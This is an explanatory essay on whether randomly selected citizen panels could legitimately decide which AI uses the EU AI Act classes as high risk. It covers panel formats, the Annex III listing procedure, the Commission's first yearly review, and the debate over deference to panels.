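# Can citizen panels legitimately decide which AI uses are high risk?

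## What citizen panels and risk tiers are

A citizen panel is a group of ordinary people, picked by lottery, who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and give a joint judgement. A risk tier is a legal category of technology uses that carries its own set of duties. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence, uses such tiers. It bans some uses, attaches heavy duties to those it classes as high risk and leaves most others alone. At present, politicians, officials and companies do the sorting. Much of it is technical, but part of it requires value judgements, such as how serious a wrongly rejected job application is compared with a faulty medical device. Governments have put such value questions to citizen panels since the 1980s. A panel's sorting of AI uses would be legitimate if it gave the people bound by the result good reason to accept it even if they disagreed.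 Whether it would do so depends on the kind of panel and on which part of the sorting it takes over.

### The main formats

Scholars call these bodies deliberative mini-publics, and organisers use many other names. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps an inventory of them. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) drew on 289 cases from 1986 to October 2019. By October 2023 the count stood at 733, according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from a non-profit institute that promotes such panels. One of the OECD study's chapters, by Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, sorts the 289 cases into twelve formats. These are the averages for four of them:

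| Format | People | Days of meetings | First to last meeting | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | 2 weeks | A report the members agree on |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks | Recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | Detailed recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | One weekend or so | Opinion figures before and after |

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, developed the consensus conference in 1987. In the Danish version, 12 to 16 people spend two weekends preparing and then question stakeholders and policymakers at a public conference (Perko, 2025). They work towards a shared text instead of taking a majority vote.

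Ned Crosby designed the citizens' jury in the United States in 1971, for 12 to 24 people meeting for three to six days in a row. The average in the table is higher because organisers in Canada and Australia recruit about 36 to 45 people and spread the meetings over several weekends. Citizens' assemblies began in British Columbia in 2004, when the province wanted people outside the political parties to design a new electoral system. The assembly figures come from only six cases, which had between 36 and 161 members. A body's name is a poor guide to its type, and Česnulaitytė moved five bodies that had called themselves assemblies into the jury category.

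The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Researchers survey a random sample, then invite its members to a weekend of briefing papers, small-group discussion and questions to competing experts. At the end they ask the original questions again, and the change in answers is the poll's result. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, support for making politicians and civil servants disclose all their communications with lobbyists fell from 89% to 59% at a London event in January 2010. Participants write no joint report, so the deliberative poll is a borderline case of a citizen panel.

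### From mandate to official answer

Panel formats differ mostly in scale and follow much the same steps. A public authority sets the mandate, which consists of a question and a promise about what the authority will do with the answer. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found in another chapter of the study that the panel only advises in the vast majority of the OECD's cases.

The lottery comes next, usually in two stages. Organisers in Canada and Australia typically post 10,000 to 20,000 letters to random addresses. They then draw the panel from the people who accept, so that it matches the population on traits such as sex, age, region and education. This second draw makes it a stratified lottery.

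Members then hear evidence. An independent team normally picks the experts and the reading. Experts presented and answered questions in 79% of the cases, but members had the right to request information or invite speakers in only 35%. Members then discuss the evidence in small groups, usually with trained facilitators who make sure everyone speaks. An assembly ends with a vote on each recommendation, usually by majority, and often attaches a minority report. A jury follows the same steps in less time.

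Finally, the authority responds to the panel's recommendations. Good practice requires it to accept or refuse each one publicly and give reasons. Officials discussed the recommendations face to face with panel members in about two-thirds of the cases.

### Surveys, consultations and referendums

Governments have older ways of finding out what people want, and all of them already touch on AI or could.

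In an opinion survey, people answer one by one and never have to reply to someone who disagrees. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a public opinion study, some respondents wanted to ban judges from using AI, a use that the AI Act treats as high risk. They argued that AI lacks empathy and cannot grasp the context of a case. A survey cannot show whether they would keep that view after two days with judges, defendants and software engineers.

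A stakeholder consultation is an open call for comments, so its participants select themselves. The European Commission, the EU's executive, ran one in June and July 2025 under the title *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk*. AFME, a finance-industry association, and Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital-rights group, both responded on 18 July. A later round, on draft guidelines, stayed open until 23 June 2026. Citizens could take part, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Feedback sought on EC guidelines for high-risk AI systems classification*, but only through an online questionnaire about how clear the guidelines were and how useful the examples were. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė cite research showing that older, male, well-educated, affluent, white and urban people take part disproportionately in open calls, and add that organised interests tend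 to dominate. Unlike a citizen panel, a consultation produces a set of separate opinions, which officials then weigh themselves.

In a referendum, every voter can take part in the decision, usually by voting yes or no. The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 shows how a panel and a referendum can work together. Its 100 members considered, among other matters, the constitution's eighth amendment, which all but banned abortion. The government called a referendum on the basis of their recommendations, and voters repealed the amendment in 2018. This division of labour makes sense on the OECD's account, in which universal suffrage does more than panels for political inclusion, although voters often decide with little information.

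### Why a law sorts uses into tiers

On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission argues for a graded law because most AI systems pose little or no risk, while a few can cause someone to miss out on a job or a public benefit without anyone being able to find out why. A single set of duties would either overburden harmless software or regulate dangerous software too lightly. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, read the tiers as different strategies for managing risk. Legislators avoid it by banning a use, reduce it by imposing requirements, or accept it where the burdens of regulation would outweigh its benefits.

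The Commission counts four tiers:

- Unacceptable risk means a ban. Social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal traits, is one example.
- High risk means that a provider may sell the system only if it meets mandatory requirements, such as running a risk management process. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs belongs here.
- Limited risk brings duties of openness. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how practitioners classify systems, gives chatbots as its example.
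- Minimal risk brings no mandatory duties. The same study's example is a classifier that does not interact with people and works in a non-sensitive field.

Gasiola and colleagues count only three tiers, because legal scholars have argued that limited risk is not a level of its own. The number of tiers matters little to the question of who should sort AI uses, because the most important boundaries are those around the high-risk tier.

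The tiers classify uses, so one technology can fall into several. For example, employers may not use AI to read workers' emotions except for medical or safety purposes, and a system that qualifies for the exception counts as high risk. The contents of each tier can also change. In July 2026 the EU legislature added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material, both of which apply from 2 December 2026. The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the change to the spread of "nudification" apps since the original law. The same law delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk uses until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

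The Act defines risk as an engineer would, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. But the harms include violations of fundamental rights such as dignity and non-discrimination, and Gasiola and colleagues point out that no EU body has presented a method for calculating such harms. They call the choice of a method political. They also hold that some methods are incompatible with protecting fundamental rights, so anyone choosing a method, including a panel, works within limits.

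### What "deciding" can mean

People who propose that citizens should decide what is high risk may have any of four jobs in mind.

Writing the criteria means setting a general test for which harms count and how far a severe but unlikely harm outweighs a mild but common one. The EU legislature did this when it passed the AI Act, though it left much of the test vague.

Writing the list means naming the uses that fall under the test. The Act lists stand-alone high-risk uses in Annex III, grouped into eight areas. The Commission can change the list through a legal procedure that has its own conditions.

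Deciding which tier one disputed use belongs in is a narrower task. An example is whether a judge's AI research assistant should be high risk or banned, as some of the survey respondents wanted. Companies already do a version of this. A provider whose system falls under Annex III may conclude that it poses no significant risk in practice and remove it from the high-risk tier. Gasiola and colleagues warn that leaving such assessments to providers invites "risk hacking", which means adjusting a measurement until the system falls into a lower class.

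Checking means reviewing a list that others wrote and objecting to the parts that look wrong. The EU institutions keep the list of banned practices under review, and they amended it in this way with the July 2026 bans.

Panels suit some of these jobs better than others. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce a practitioners' checklist under which an issue is unfit for public deliberation if it is purely technical, needs only a yes or a no, or has already been decided, so that the public would merely approve it. By that standard, writing criteria is the best fit because it consists of trade-offs between values. Placing a single use in a tier is close to a yes-or-no question and can depend on technical detail. A panel that checks the list may merely approve decisions already made unless its objections can reopen the list.

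The checklist is advice from experience, and not every panel has followed it. In 2017 the South Korean government convened 471 citizens for three days to settle the yes-or-no question of whether work on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, should resume. The citizens favoured resuming, and the government followed their recommendation.

The jobs also differ in how much authority they give a panel. A panel that set criteria binding on everyone would be doing part of a parliament's work, and it would need a much stronger claim to legitimacy than one that submits objections to the Commission for a response.

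### Four doubts

The case for a panel has to answer the same doubts whatever the panel's job, including doubts about who sits on it. If organisers post 10,000 letters to fill 40 seats, the panel consists of people who were willing to take part. Matching them to the census on age and education does not remove the difference between them and people who were not.

Another question is whether lay people can judge the matter at all. Four days is a typical length for a jury, and even practitioners who work with the AI Act's classification rules find them difficult. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė note that members sometimes adopt experts' proposals, particularly the more technical ones. That may be sensible, but it may also mean that the experts made the decision.

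Control over a panel is harder to see from outside. *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) describes the Danish consensus conference, where a planning committee of six to eight professional experts approves the introductory material and draws up the list of experts from which the citizens choose. The citizens write their own questions and report, but they work with the committee's approved material and list of experts. A ministry, company or campaign that influenced the material or the list could influence the report without speaking to any panel member.

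It remains unclear how often authorities act on panels' recommendations. The OECD had data on what happened afterwards for only 55 of 289 cases. In about three-quarters of those 55, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. That share may overstate the overall rate, because an authority that shelved a panel's report has little reason to record having done so.

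## How AI uses are listed as high risk today

Under the AI Act, lay people's only formal role in the high-risk list is answering public consultations about it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, wrote the list into the law in 2024. Companies judge whether their own products fall under it. The Commission interprets the list, reviews it every year and has a limited power to change it. A citizen panel can contribute most where this work calls for value judgements.

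### Two routes into the tier

Article 6 sets out a product route and a list route. The product route covers AI in goods that EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high risk on this route if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the product must pass an assessment by an outside body. The classification follows from the product laws named in Annex I of the Act, so this route needs no list of AI uses.

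The list route relies on Annex III, which names particular uses within each of its eight areas. A system is high risk by this route only if its provider intends it for one of those uses, rather than for something else in the same area. The examples below come from the European Commission's overview of the Act and from its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first yearly review of the list.

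| Point | Area | Example of a high-risk use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biometrics | Reading people's emotions, outside workplaces and schools |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure | Safety components in transport networks |
| 3 | Education and training | Scoring exams |
| 4 | Employment | Sorting job applicants' CVs |
| 5 | Essential services | Credit scoring |
| 6 | Law enforcement | Assessing the danger to victims of domestic violence |
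| 7 | Migration and border control | Identifying migrants' faces through cameras |
| 8 | Justice and democratic processes | Influencing how people vote |

The Digital Omnibus, the law that postponed the tier's duties, is officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the EU's text of the law, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The law was signed on 8 July, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an entry in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a notice from the transport-technology partnership ERTICO. Duties on the product route start on 2 August 2028, later than those on the list route. Lawmakers attributed the postponement to delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations.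 Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only bought itself time.

Besides moving dates, the Omnibus narrowed the product route. An AI feature that serves only convenience, performance or user assistance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Lawmakers also removed machinery from the products directly subject to the Act's high-risk rules, and machinery law will set the rules for AI in machines instead. Such changes attract little public attention, but a new definition can take more systems out of the high-risk tier than deleting a use from Annex III.

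### What the provider decides

The provider, meaning the company or public body that develops a system or sells it under its own name, is the first to apply the list. Providers must work out a system's intended use before they put it on the market. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that a system can be high risk because of its intended use alone, even if nobody ever uses it that way. The draft guidelines treat several linked systems as one if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk tier by splitting a product into parts that look harmless.

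Under Article 6(3), a provider may exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk tier if the system has no material influence on the decision. *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a commentary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, gives the Commission's examples, which include software that classifies documents, reorganises information or supplies references to regulations without assessing the case at hand. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

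Providers must document why they rely on the exemption before the system goes on the market, and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The Omnibus kept the registration duty, described in its recitals as crucial for public accountability, but reduced the information providers must enter. The full reasoning for an exemption therefore stays in the company's files, and a panel checking these decisions would need an authority to obtain them.

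### How the Commission reads the list

Many of the practical boundaries will come from European Commission guidelines. The Commission was due to publish them in February 2026 and released a draft on 19 May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The draft has one part on general principles, one on products and one on Annex III, with examples of systems that should and should not count as high risk.

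The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's reading. An example in the guidelines can therefore settle a disputed use's risk tier in practice, without a vote or amendment. In its yearly review, the Commission referred several contested uses to the guidelines, including some that respondents had wanted added to the list.

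The Commission extended the consultation on the draft from 23 June to 23 July 2026. Borak (2026) reports in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups objected that the text left legal uncertainties and could classify too many systems as high risk, including general-purpose AI. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. No final version had appeared by the start of December.

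### How the list can change

Article 7 lets the Commission amend Annex III by delegated act, a legal act that changes non-essential parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. The article sets two conditions for adding or modifying a use (*Article 7*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The system must be intended for use in one of the eight existing areas, and it must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that is "equivalent to, or greater than" the risk from systems already on the list.

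The wording doesn't specify which listed use a new one must be compared with. Credit scoring and police facial recognition are both on the list, and a new use could be as risky as credit scoring but far less risky than facial recognition. Someone has to choose the comparison, and choosing the least risky listed use would let in many more new uses than choosing the riskiest.

The Commission can remove a use from the list only if it finds that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law.

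Elected politicians keep a veto, because a delegated act takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power at any time. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. The Commission cannot use the power yet, because the Omnibus postponed Article 7 along with the high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III.

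A delegated act cannot create a new area. If a harmful use fits none of the eight areas, the Parliament and the Council must amend the law itself. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on whether the areas need extending.

### Facts and values in the eleven criteria

To decide whether a new use is as risky as the listed ones, the Commission must consider eleven criteria, which take different kinds of work to assess.

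| Criterion in Article 7(2) | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| (a) Intended purpose | Reading the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents |
| (b) Extent of use, present and likely | Measurement, with a forecast |
| (c) Nature and amount of the data | Measurement. EU data law already defines the sensitive kinds, such as health data |
| (d) Autonomy, and whether a human can override the system | Technical testing, and observation of what staff do |
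| (e) Harm so far, or significant concerns about likely harm | Counting reports and allegations, then judging which concerns are significant |
| (f) Potential extent of the harm | Estimates of numbers, then a value judgement about intensity, spread and unequal effects |
| (g) Dependence on the outcome | Finding out what alternatives exist, then judging whether opting out is reasonably possible |
| (h) Imbalance of power, or vulnerability | Mostly a value judgement, on top of social facts |
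| (i) Whether the outcome is easy to correct or reverse | Technical assessment. By law, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse |
| (j) Size and likelihood of the benefits | Estimates, then a value judgement about whose benefit outweighs whose harm |
| (k) Protection under existing EU law | Legal analysis |

Experts are better placed than a panel to assess an AI system's purpose, extent of use, data and autonomy, as well as existing law. A panel could do little on these points except ask whether the evidence is complete.

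The criterion on the potential extent of harm covers both intensity and the number of people affected, but includes no rule for weighing one against the other. Suppose that one system wrongly flags a few hundred people on housing benefit for fraud, and another marks every pupil in a country slightly too low. A statistician can estimate how many people each system affects and their likely losses, but no calculation shows whether the unjust fraud investigations are worse than the small unfairness to every pupil.

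Imbalance of power poses a similar problem. Researchers can find out how many workers in an industry could easily find another job, but not how much dependence on an employer is enough to justify extra duties on the software the employer buys. Benefits pose a different difficulty, because they often go to different people from those who bear the risk. A camera system at a festival may make the crowd safer while exposing a few visitors to wrongful suspicion.

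The Act does not weight the eleven criteria or give a formula for combining them. The European Commission says it has "a certain margin of discretion" in applying them, as long as it considers them all. Commission officials make most of the procedure's value judgements when they exercise that discretion.

In the review, for example, the Commission considered AI cameras, reported in the news, that detect traffic offences or track the density of crowds. It concluded that these uses do not pose a risk equivalent to the listed police uses, mainly because traffic fines intrude less on people's lives than criminal penalties, and because crowd cameras serve safety without directly affecting rights. Both reasons are sensible, but they depend on a view of what the harm is. Somebody who minds being watched in public, whatever the penalty, would weigh the same facts differently. A panel's reasoned opinion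 would therefore add something to the file on such questions.

### The first yearly review

*Article 112* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III and the list of bans need amending. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, must "undertake to develop an objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels. A citizen panel would be one way to make the method participative. For the first review, COM(2026) 234 of 20 May 2026, the Commission questioned the member states, held an open consultation and searched databases of AI incidents.

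Many of the member states present at meetings of the AI Board, where they coordinate the Act's enforcement, saw no need to change Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. They argued that it was too early, since the high-risk rules did not yet apply and the guidelines were missing.

The consultation of June and July 2025 drew 547 responses. Organisations sent 409 of them:

| Type of organisation | Responses |
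|---|---|
| Companies | 150 |
| Associations | 93 |
| Other organisations | 81 |
| Civil society organisations | 56 |
| Research institutes, universities and think tanks | 24 |
| Consumer organisations | 5 |

Companies thus outnumbered consumer organisations by thirty to one. The Commission names the general public among the groups it wanted to hear, but most of the other 138 respondents, who answered as individuals, had a professional interest in AI. They included 35 independent experts, 34 providers of AI systems, 28 academics and 13 deployers, meaning people or bodies that use an AI system in their work. Another 14 reported ties to civil society groups, business associations, supervisory authorities or other operators. Only 14 people, under 3% of all respondents, ticked "other", the one category in which a citizen without a professional interest in AI would naturally appear.

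These figures do not prove that industry steered the result, because the Commission did not count votes and tested each suggestion against the legal criteria. Civil society groups also sent 56 responses, and one response may speak for many people. Before that test, though, the mix of respondents affects which uses the Commission hears about and whose experience the arguments draw on.

A weaker point in the Commission's method is that it counted silence as agreement. It reported that a substantial number of stakeholders considered the list of high-risk uses adequate, but this group included everyone who skipped the question. About 20% of respondents proposed additions or extensions to Annex III, or new areas, and it is unclear how many of the others had an opinion. A panel whose members had each heard the evidence and voted would have produced a clearer figure, although from far fewer people.

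The Commission relied mainly on the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor for evidence of actual harm. The monitor uses AI to collect incidents from public sources, mostly news coverage, and held 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. Around 30% deserved closer study, and about a third of those, some 380, probably concerned areas in Annex III. The Commission acknowledged that the entries are short, incomplete and unverified, and that many come from outside Europe.

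News coverage also often misses the harms that much of the list is meant to address. Newspapers report deepfake scandals, but a tenant or job applicant rejected by software may never learn that software was involved, so no incident enters the database. A method based on documented incidents will therefore tend to miss harms that are hard to see.

The Commission requires "a demonstrable and comparable risk" before it will amend Annex III, so technological novelty or public concern alone is not enough. There is a good argument for this, since a passing scare should not impose costly duties on a whole industry. To get a use listed under this rule, a panel would have to do more than report that its members were worried. It would have to show that the use's risk matches that of a use already on the list, or give reasons for weighing a known harm more heavily than the Commission had.

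The review led to no change in Annex III. The Commission's answers to some of the suggestions and incidents were as follows.

| Use | Who or what raised it | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Learning tools for self-study | A member state | In most cases not an equivalent risk |
| Deciding on driving or firearms licences | A member state | Scant evidence, so monitor |
| Tenant screening, and car or home insurance | Stakeholders | Clarify some points in the guidelines, and monitor |
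| Debt collection | Stakeholders | Monitor, especially for vulnerable consumers |
| Emotion recognition in migration, as a candidate for a ban | Stakeholders | No evidence yet that high-risk duties are too weak |
| Political disinformation | Incident data | Check whether the existing entry on elections covers it |

The answer on licences is in tension with the Omnibus, which the legislature adopted a few weeks later. The Omnibus's recitals cite scoring tools for public permits and licences as an example of systems whose biases can restrict rights or exclude certain groups from public services. The lawmakers used the example to justify letting providers process sensitive data to correct bias, and did not change the tools' risk tier. The two documents are legally compatible, but they suggest that "scant evidence" reflects the threshold applied as much as the harm.

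The clearest gap the Commission found was in the bans, which did not yet cover sexual deepfakes or child abuse material. The legislature added both to the bans in July.

### The case of companion chatbots

AI companions and chatbots for emotional support were among the uses respondents raised most persistently. One member state also asked whether self-help therapy bots should be classed as high risk if they are not medical devices. Their makers present them as wellbeing tools, but the bots can influence decisions about mental health and may handle sensitive personal data.

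The Commission answered that several existing rules already cover these systems. A chatbot that treats a medical condition falls under the Medical Device Regulation. The worst cases may fall under the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. A chatbot that reads its user's emotions may be high risk under the biometrics heading. Providers must also ensure that users know they are talking to a machine, and the EU's platform and data protection laws may apply. Most of the remaining chatbots match no use in Annex III. The Commission decided to monitor how the existing rules work and collect evidence before considering any amendment.

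This response is legally defensible, but it addresses only which rules apply. The member state and the stakeholders had also asked how serious the harm is. A disclosure notice does little for a lonely user who knows the companion is a machine and depends on it anyway. Deciding how much protection such a person should have means weighing it against the burden on the many users who enjoy the service or benefit from it, and practitioners consider this kind of trade-off suitable for a panel.

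Even if a panel firmly judged companionship to be high risk, a delegated act might not be enough to add it, because none of the eight headings obviously covers it. The next compulsory report on the headings is not due until 2028. A panel could still contribute its judgement to the yearly review, for which the Commission must consider the findings of the AI Board, the Parliament, the Council and "other relevant bodies or sources".

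The Act's Advisory Forum, another stakeholder body, discussed AI companions as one possible topic for its advice when it met in Brussels on 16 November 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Its members elected two co-chairs for the next two years, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe for the non-commercial side and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese AI company Starkdata for the commercial side.

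## The arguments for and against giving the decision to citizen panels

Tenant screening software gives landlords a score or a recommendation for each person who applies to rent a home. In its first yearly review of Annex III, the Commission left it off the list and chose to monitor it. Anyone who thinks a citizen panel should make that decision instead has to defend four claims:

1. Calling a risk "high" takes a value judgement as well as facts.
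2. Such judgements should answer to the people who have to live with them.
3. A panel chosen by lottery can stand in for those people.
4. Therefore the panel may decide.

Most critics of panels attack the last two. Many of them would still let a panel advise the authorities or check their work.

### Calling a risk high takes a value judgement

*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of error in going beyond the evidence. Heather Douglas, its best-known recent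 defender, holds that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error when deciding how much evidence to require.

In deciding whether to list tenant-screening software as high risk, the Commission can make two mistakes. It can list a harmless tool, which burdens firms and landlords, or leave out a harmful one, which leaves some applicants without a home. Let p be the experts' estimate of the probability that the software is as harmful as a use already on the list. If L is how bad a needless listing is and M is how bad a missed harm is, listing is the better choice when p is greater than L / (L + M). Someone who thinks a missed harm is four times as bad as a needless listing should list the software once p passes 20%. Someone who thinks a needless listing is four times as bad should wait until p passes 80%. If the experts' estimate is 40%, these two people will disagree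 even though they accept the same evidence. In demanding "a demonstrable and comparable risk", the Commission is therefore also taking a view about which mistake is worse.

Rudner's critics reply that scientists need only report the probability and can leave the decision to others. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, which again requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks that Rudner's defenders have refuted neither the first objection, which came from Richard Jeffrey, nor Isaac Levi's objection that the argument confuses deciding how to act with deciding what to believe. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's version, and rebuilds the argument for scientists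 who advise governments.

The outcome of this dispute about scientists matters little for the high-risk list, because the Commission must not only form a belief about tenant screening but also decide whether to impose duties on it. Even if Jeffrey is right that experts can simply report a probability, whoever receives it has to make the value judgement.

*Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, reached a related conclusion from the record of government risk studies. One of its examples is the US Environmental Protection Agency's $6 million reassessment of the chemical dioxin, which drew on an estimated $1 billion of research and still could not settle how dangerous dioxin was. Even an agreed estimate of the cancer risk would not have shown whether it was fair to put another toxic site in a community that already had several. Similarly, a precise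 error rate for tenant screening would not settle whether landlords should be scoring people at all. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) applies the point to AI, arguing that someone must define which risks matter before any calculation can begin.

The committee did not conclude that every risk needs public debate. It noted that people had long trusted the institutions responsible for aircraft, food and earthquake engineering without understanding the technology, and that contentious decisions were few but usually important. It also accepted standard routines for large classes of similar decisions, as long as the choice to use a routine was subject to "broad deliberation". Risk tiers are such a routine, so on this view the criteria for the high-risk tier deserve public debate more than the classification of each product does. However, the committee wanted to involve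 "interested and affected parties", which in this case would mean landlords, tenants and software firms. This supports public involvement, but does not by itself support choosing participants by lottery.

The best objection to a panel at this stage is that the EU's legislators have already made the value judgements, so only expert work remains. Gasiola and colleagues describe the risk tiers as the result of legislators weighing the harm to people's rights against the legitimate purposes of the firms and authorities that use AI. Parliament and the Council had the authority to make that decision, and a panel has no obvious right to overturn it.

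This objection works for uses that the law already lists or bans. It is weaker for uses the legislators left open, because there the Commission chooses the comparison and weighs the criteria. That work is not purely technical, since somebody has to decide whether losing a flat through a faulty score is as serious as losing a loan. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* lists biases in how people see risk, such as judging it by whether they chose it and how much control they have over it. But the Act also counts a person's dependence on the outcome and ability to opt out, so at least part of this supposed bias is a concern the law shares.

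### The judgement should answer to the people who live with it

An expert may reply that classification should get the answer right, and that asking the public adds nothing if the public knows less. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whose *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019) is the main critique of panels with binding powers, rejects this view. Her *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) argues that scientists may ignore ideas that others disproved long ago, but political decisions force rules on people who have an equal right to make them. Those people must be able to see why the rules are right, so that they can follow them out of conviction as well as fear of punishment. Even a majority that is sure of its facts therefore owes the minority reasons. Giving reasons also exposes the majority to counterarguments, and sometimes the minority turns out to be right.

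For tenant screening, the principle requires someone to explain the decision to software firms and landlords, who would have new duties, and to rejected applicants, who would be harmed without those duties. It doesn't settle how much say each group should have. In most EU countries, a lottery across the whole population would give most of the seats to people whose household owns their home. The question is fairly remote for them, which may make them fairer judges or less informed ones.

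Lafont holds that a majority cannot legitimately settle questions about basic rights just by outvoting the minority, and that people must be able to contest such decisions, in court if necessary. The AI Act's idea of harm includes violations of fundamental rights, so neither a panel's vote nor a parliament's on whether a use is acceptable should be final. For example, a tenant who suffers discrimination would still need access to a court.

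The principle also supports giving the decision to an elected parliament at least as much as to a panel. It is an objection to leaving value judgements to officials who answer to the public only indirectly, as the Commission's staff do. A panel is only one way to avoid that, and its claim to decide depends on whether its members can speak for everyone else.

### Whether a panel can stand in for the public

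Supporters give different reasons for thinking that citizen panels can legitimately make this decision. James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, treats a panel's conclusions as evidence of what the public would think if everyone had good information and time to discuss the issue. Hélène Landemore, whose *Open Democracy* (2020) makes the case for bodies chosen by lot, argues that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance to govern, whatever their wealth or connections, and that a diverse group solves problems better than a uniform one. Landemore and Audrey Tang have since proposed a global assembly on advanced AI in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026).

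Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren argue more modestly that nobody has time to study every public question, so people rely on others, and a panel could be one of the bodies they rely on. Warren and Gastil (2015), in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, say such trust makes sense only if the trusted person or body is competent and has interests aligned with those of the person who trusts it. Politicians usually know their subject but reason towards goals they already hold. Most citizens have fewer fixed goals but know less, so a panel that has studied an issue may combine knowledge with an open mind.

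British Columbia's citizens' assembly lends some support to the idea that voters will trust a citizen panel on a question they know little about. After the assembly recommended a new voting system, 57.7% of voters backed it in a 2005 referendum, just short of the required 60%. Few voters knew much about the system, but surveys found that they were more likely to support it if they saw the assembly's members as people like themselves who had the public interest in mind. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39% voted yes. Warren and Gastil attribute the fall to the assembly having faded from memory, which is plausible, but other things could also have changed in those four years.

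The evidence from Oregon is stronger because it includes an experiment. The state convenes panels of about two dozen voters, who study a ballot measure for several days and write a one-page statement that goes to every registered household. In 2010 a measure on mandatory minimum sentences had close to 70% support, but the panel opposed it by 21 votes to 3. In an online experiment, about two-thirds of people who had not seen the panel's statement favoured the measure, compared with 40% of those who had read it. Evaluators rated the Oregon panels highly except on how far members examined the value questions behind each measure. That weakness is important for AI classification, because value questions are the main reason to involve a panel.

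In both cases voters made the final decision and were free to ignore the panel's reasons or vote the other way. No vote would follow a panel's ruling on tenant screening, so the findings show that people can use a panel's advice, but not that they would accept a binding decision from one.

### Lafont's charge of blind deference

Lafont calls deference "blind" when people have no reason to expect that the decision will match what they would have chosen themselves if they had the relevant information. An example is a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin. Deferring without knowing the subject is not necessarily blind, since someone who knows nothing about housing law can sensibly follow a tenants' union that shares their values. Consent does not solve the problem, because people who freely hand all power to a dictator are not governing themselves, even if they can take it back later.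 On this view, a public that has to accept whatever a panel decides is deferring blindly.

MacKenzie and Warren propose that citizens with no view on an issue follow the panel's majority. Lafont replies that, unless the panel is unanimous, outsiders have no more reason to think that the majority shares their values than that the minority does. For a truly random panel, this seems too strong. If 90 of 100 members support listing tenant screening after hearing the evidence, an outsider who knows nothing else can reasonably guess that they would probably have joined the 90. Warren and Gastil build on this reasoning and would let panels decide on others' behalf only under certain conditions, especially when members reach consensus or a large majority. More than 90% of the British Columbia assembly's members supported its proposal.

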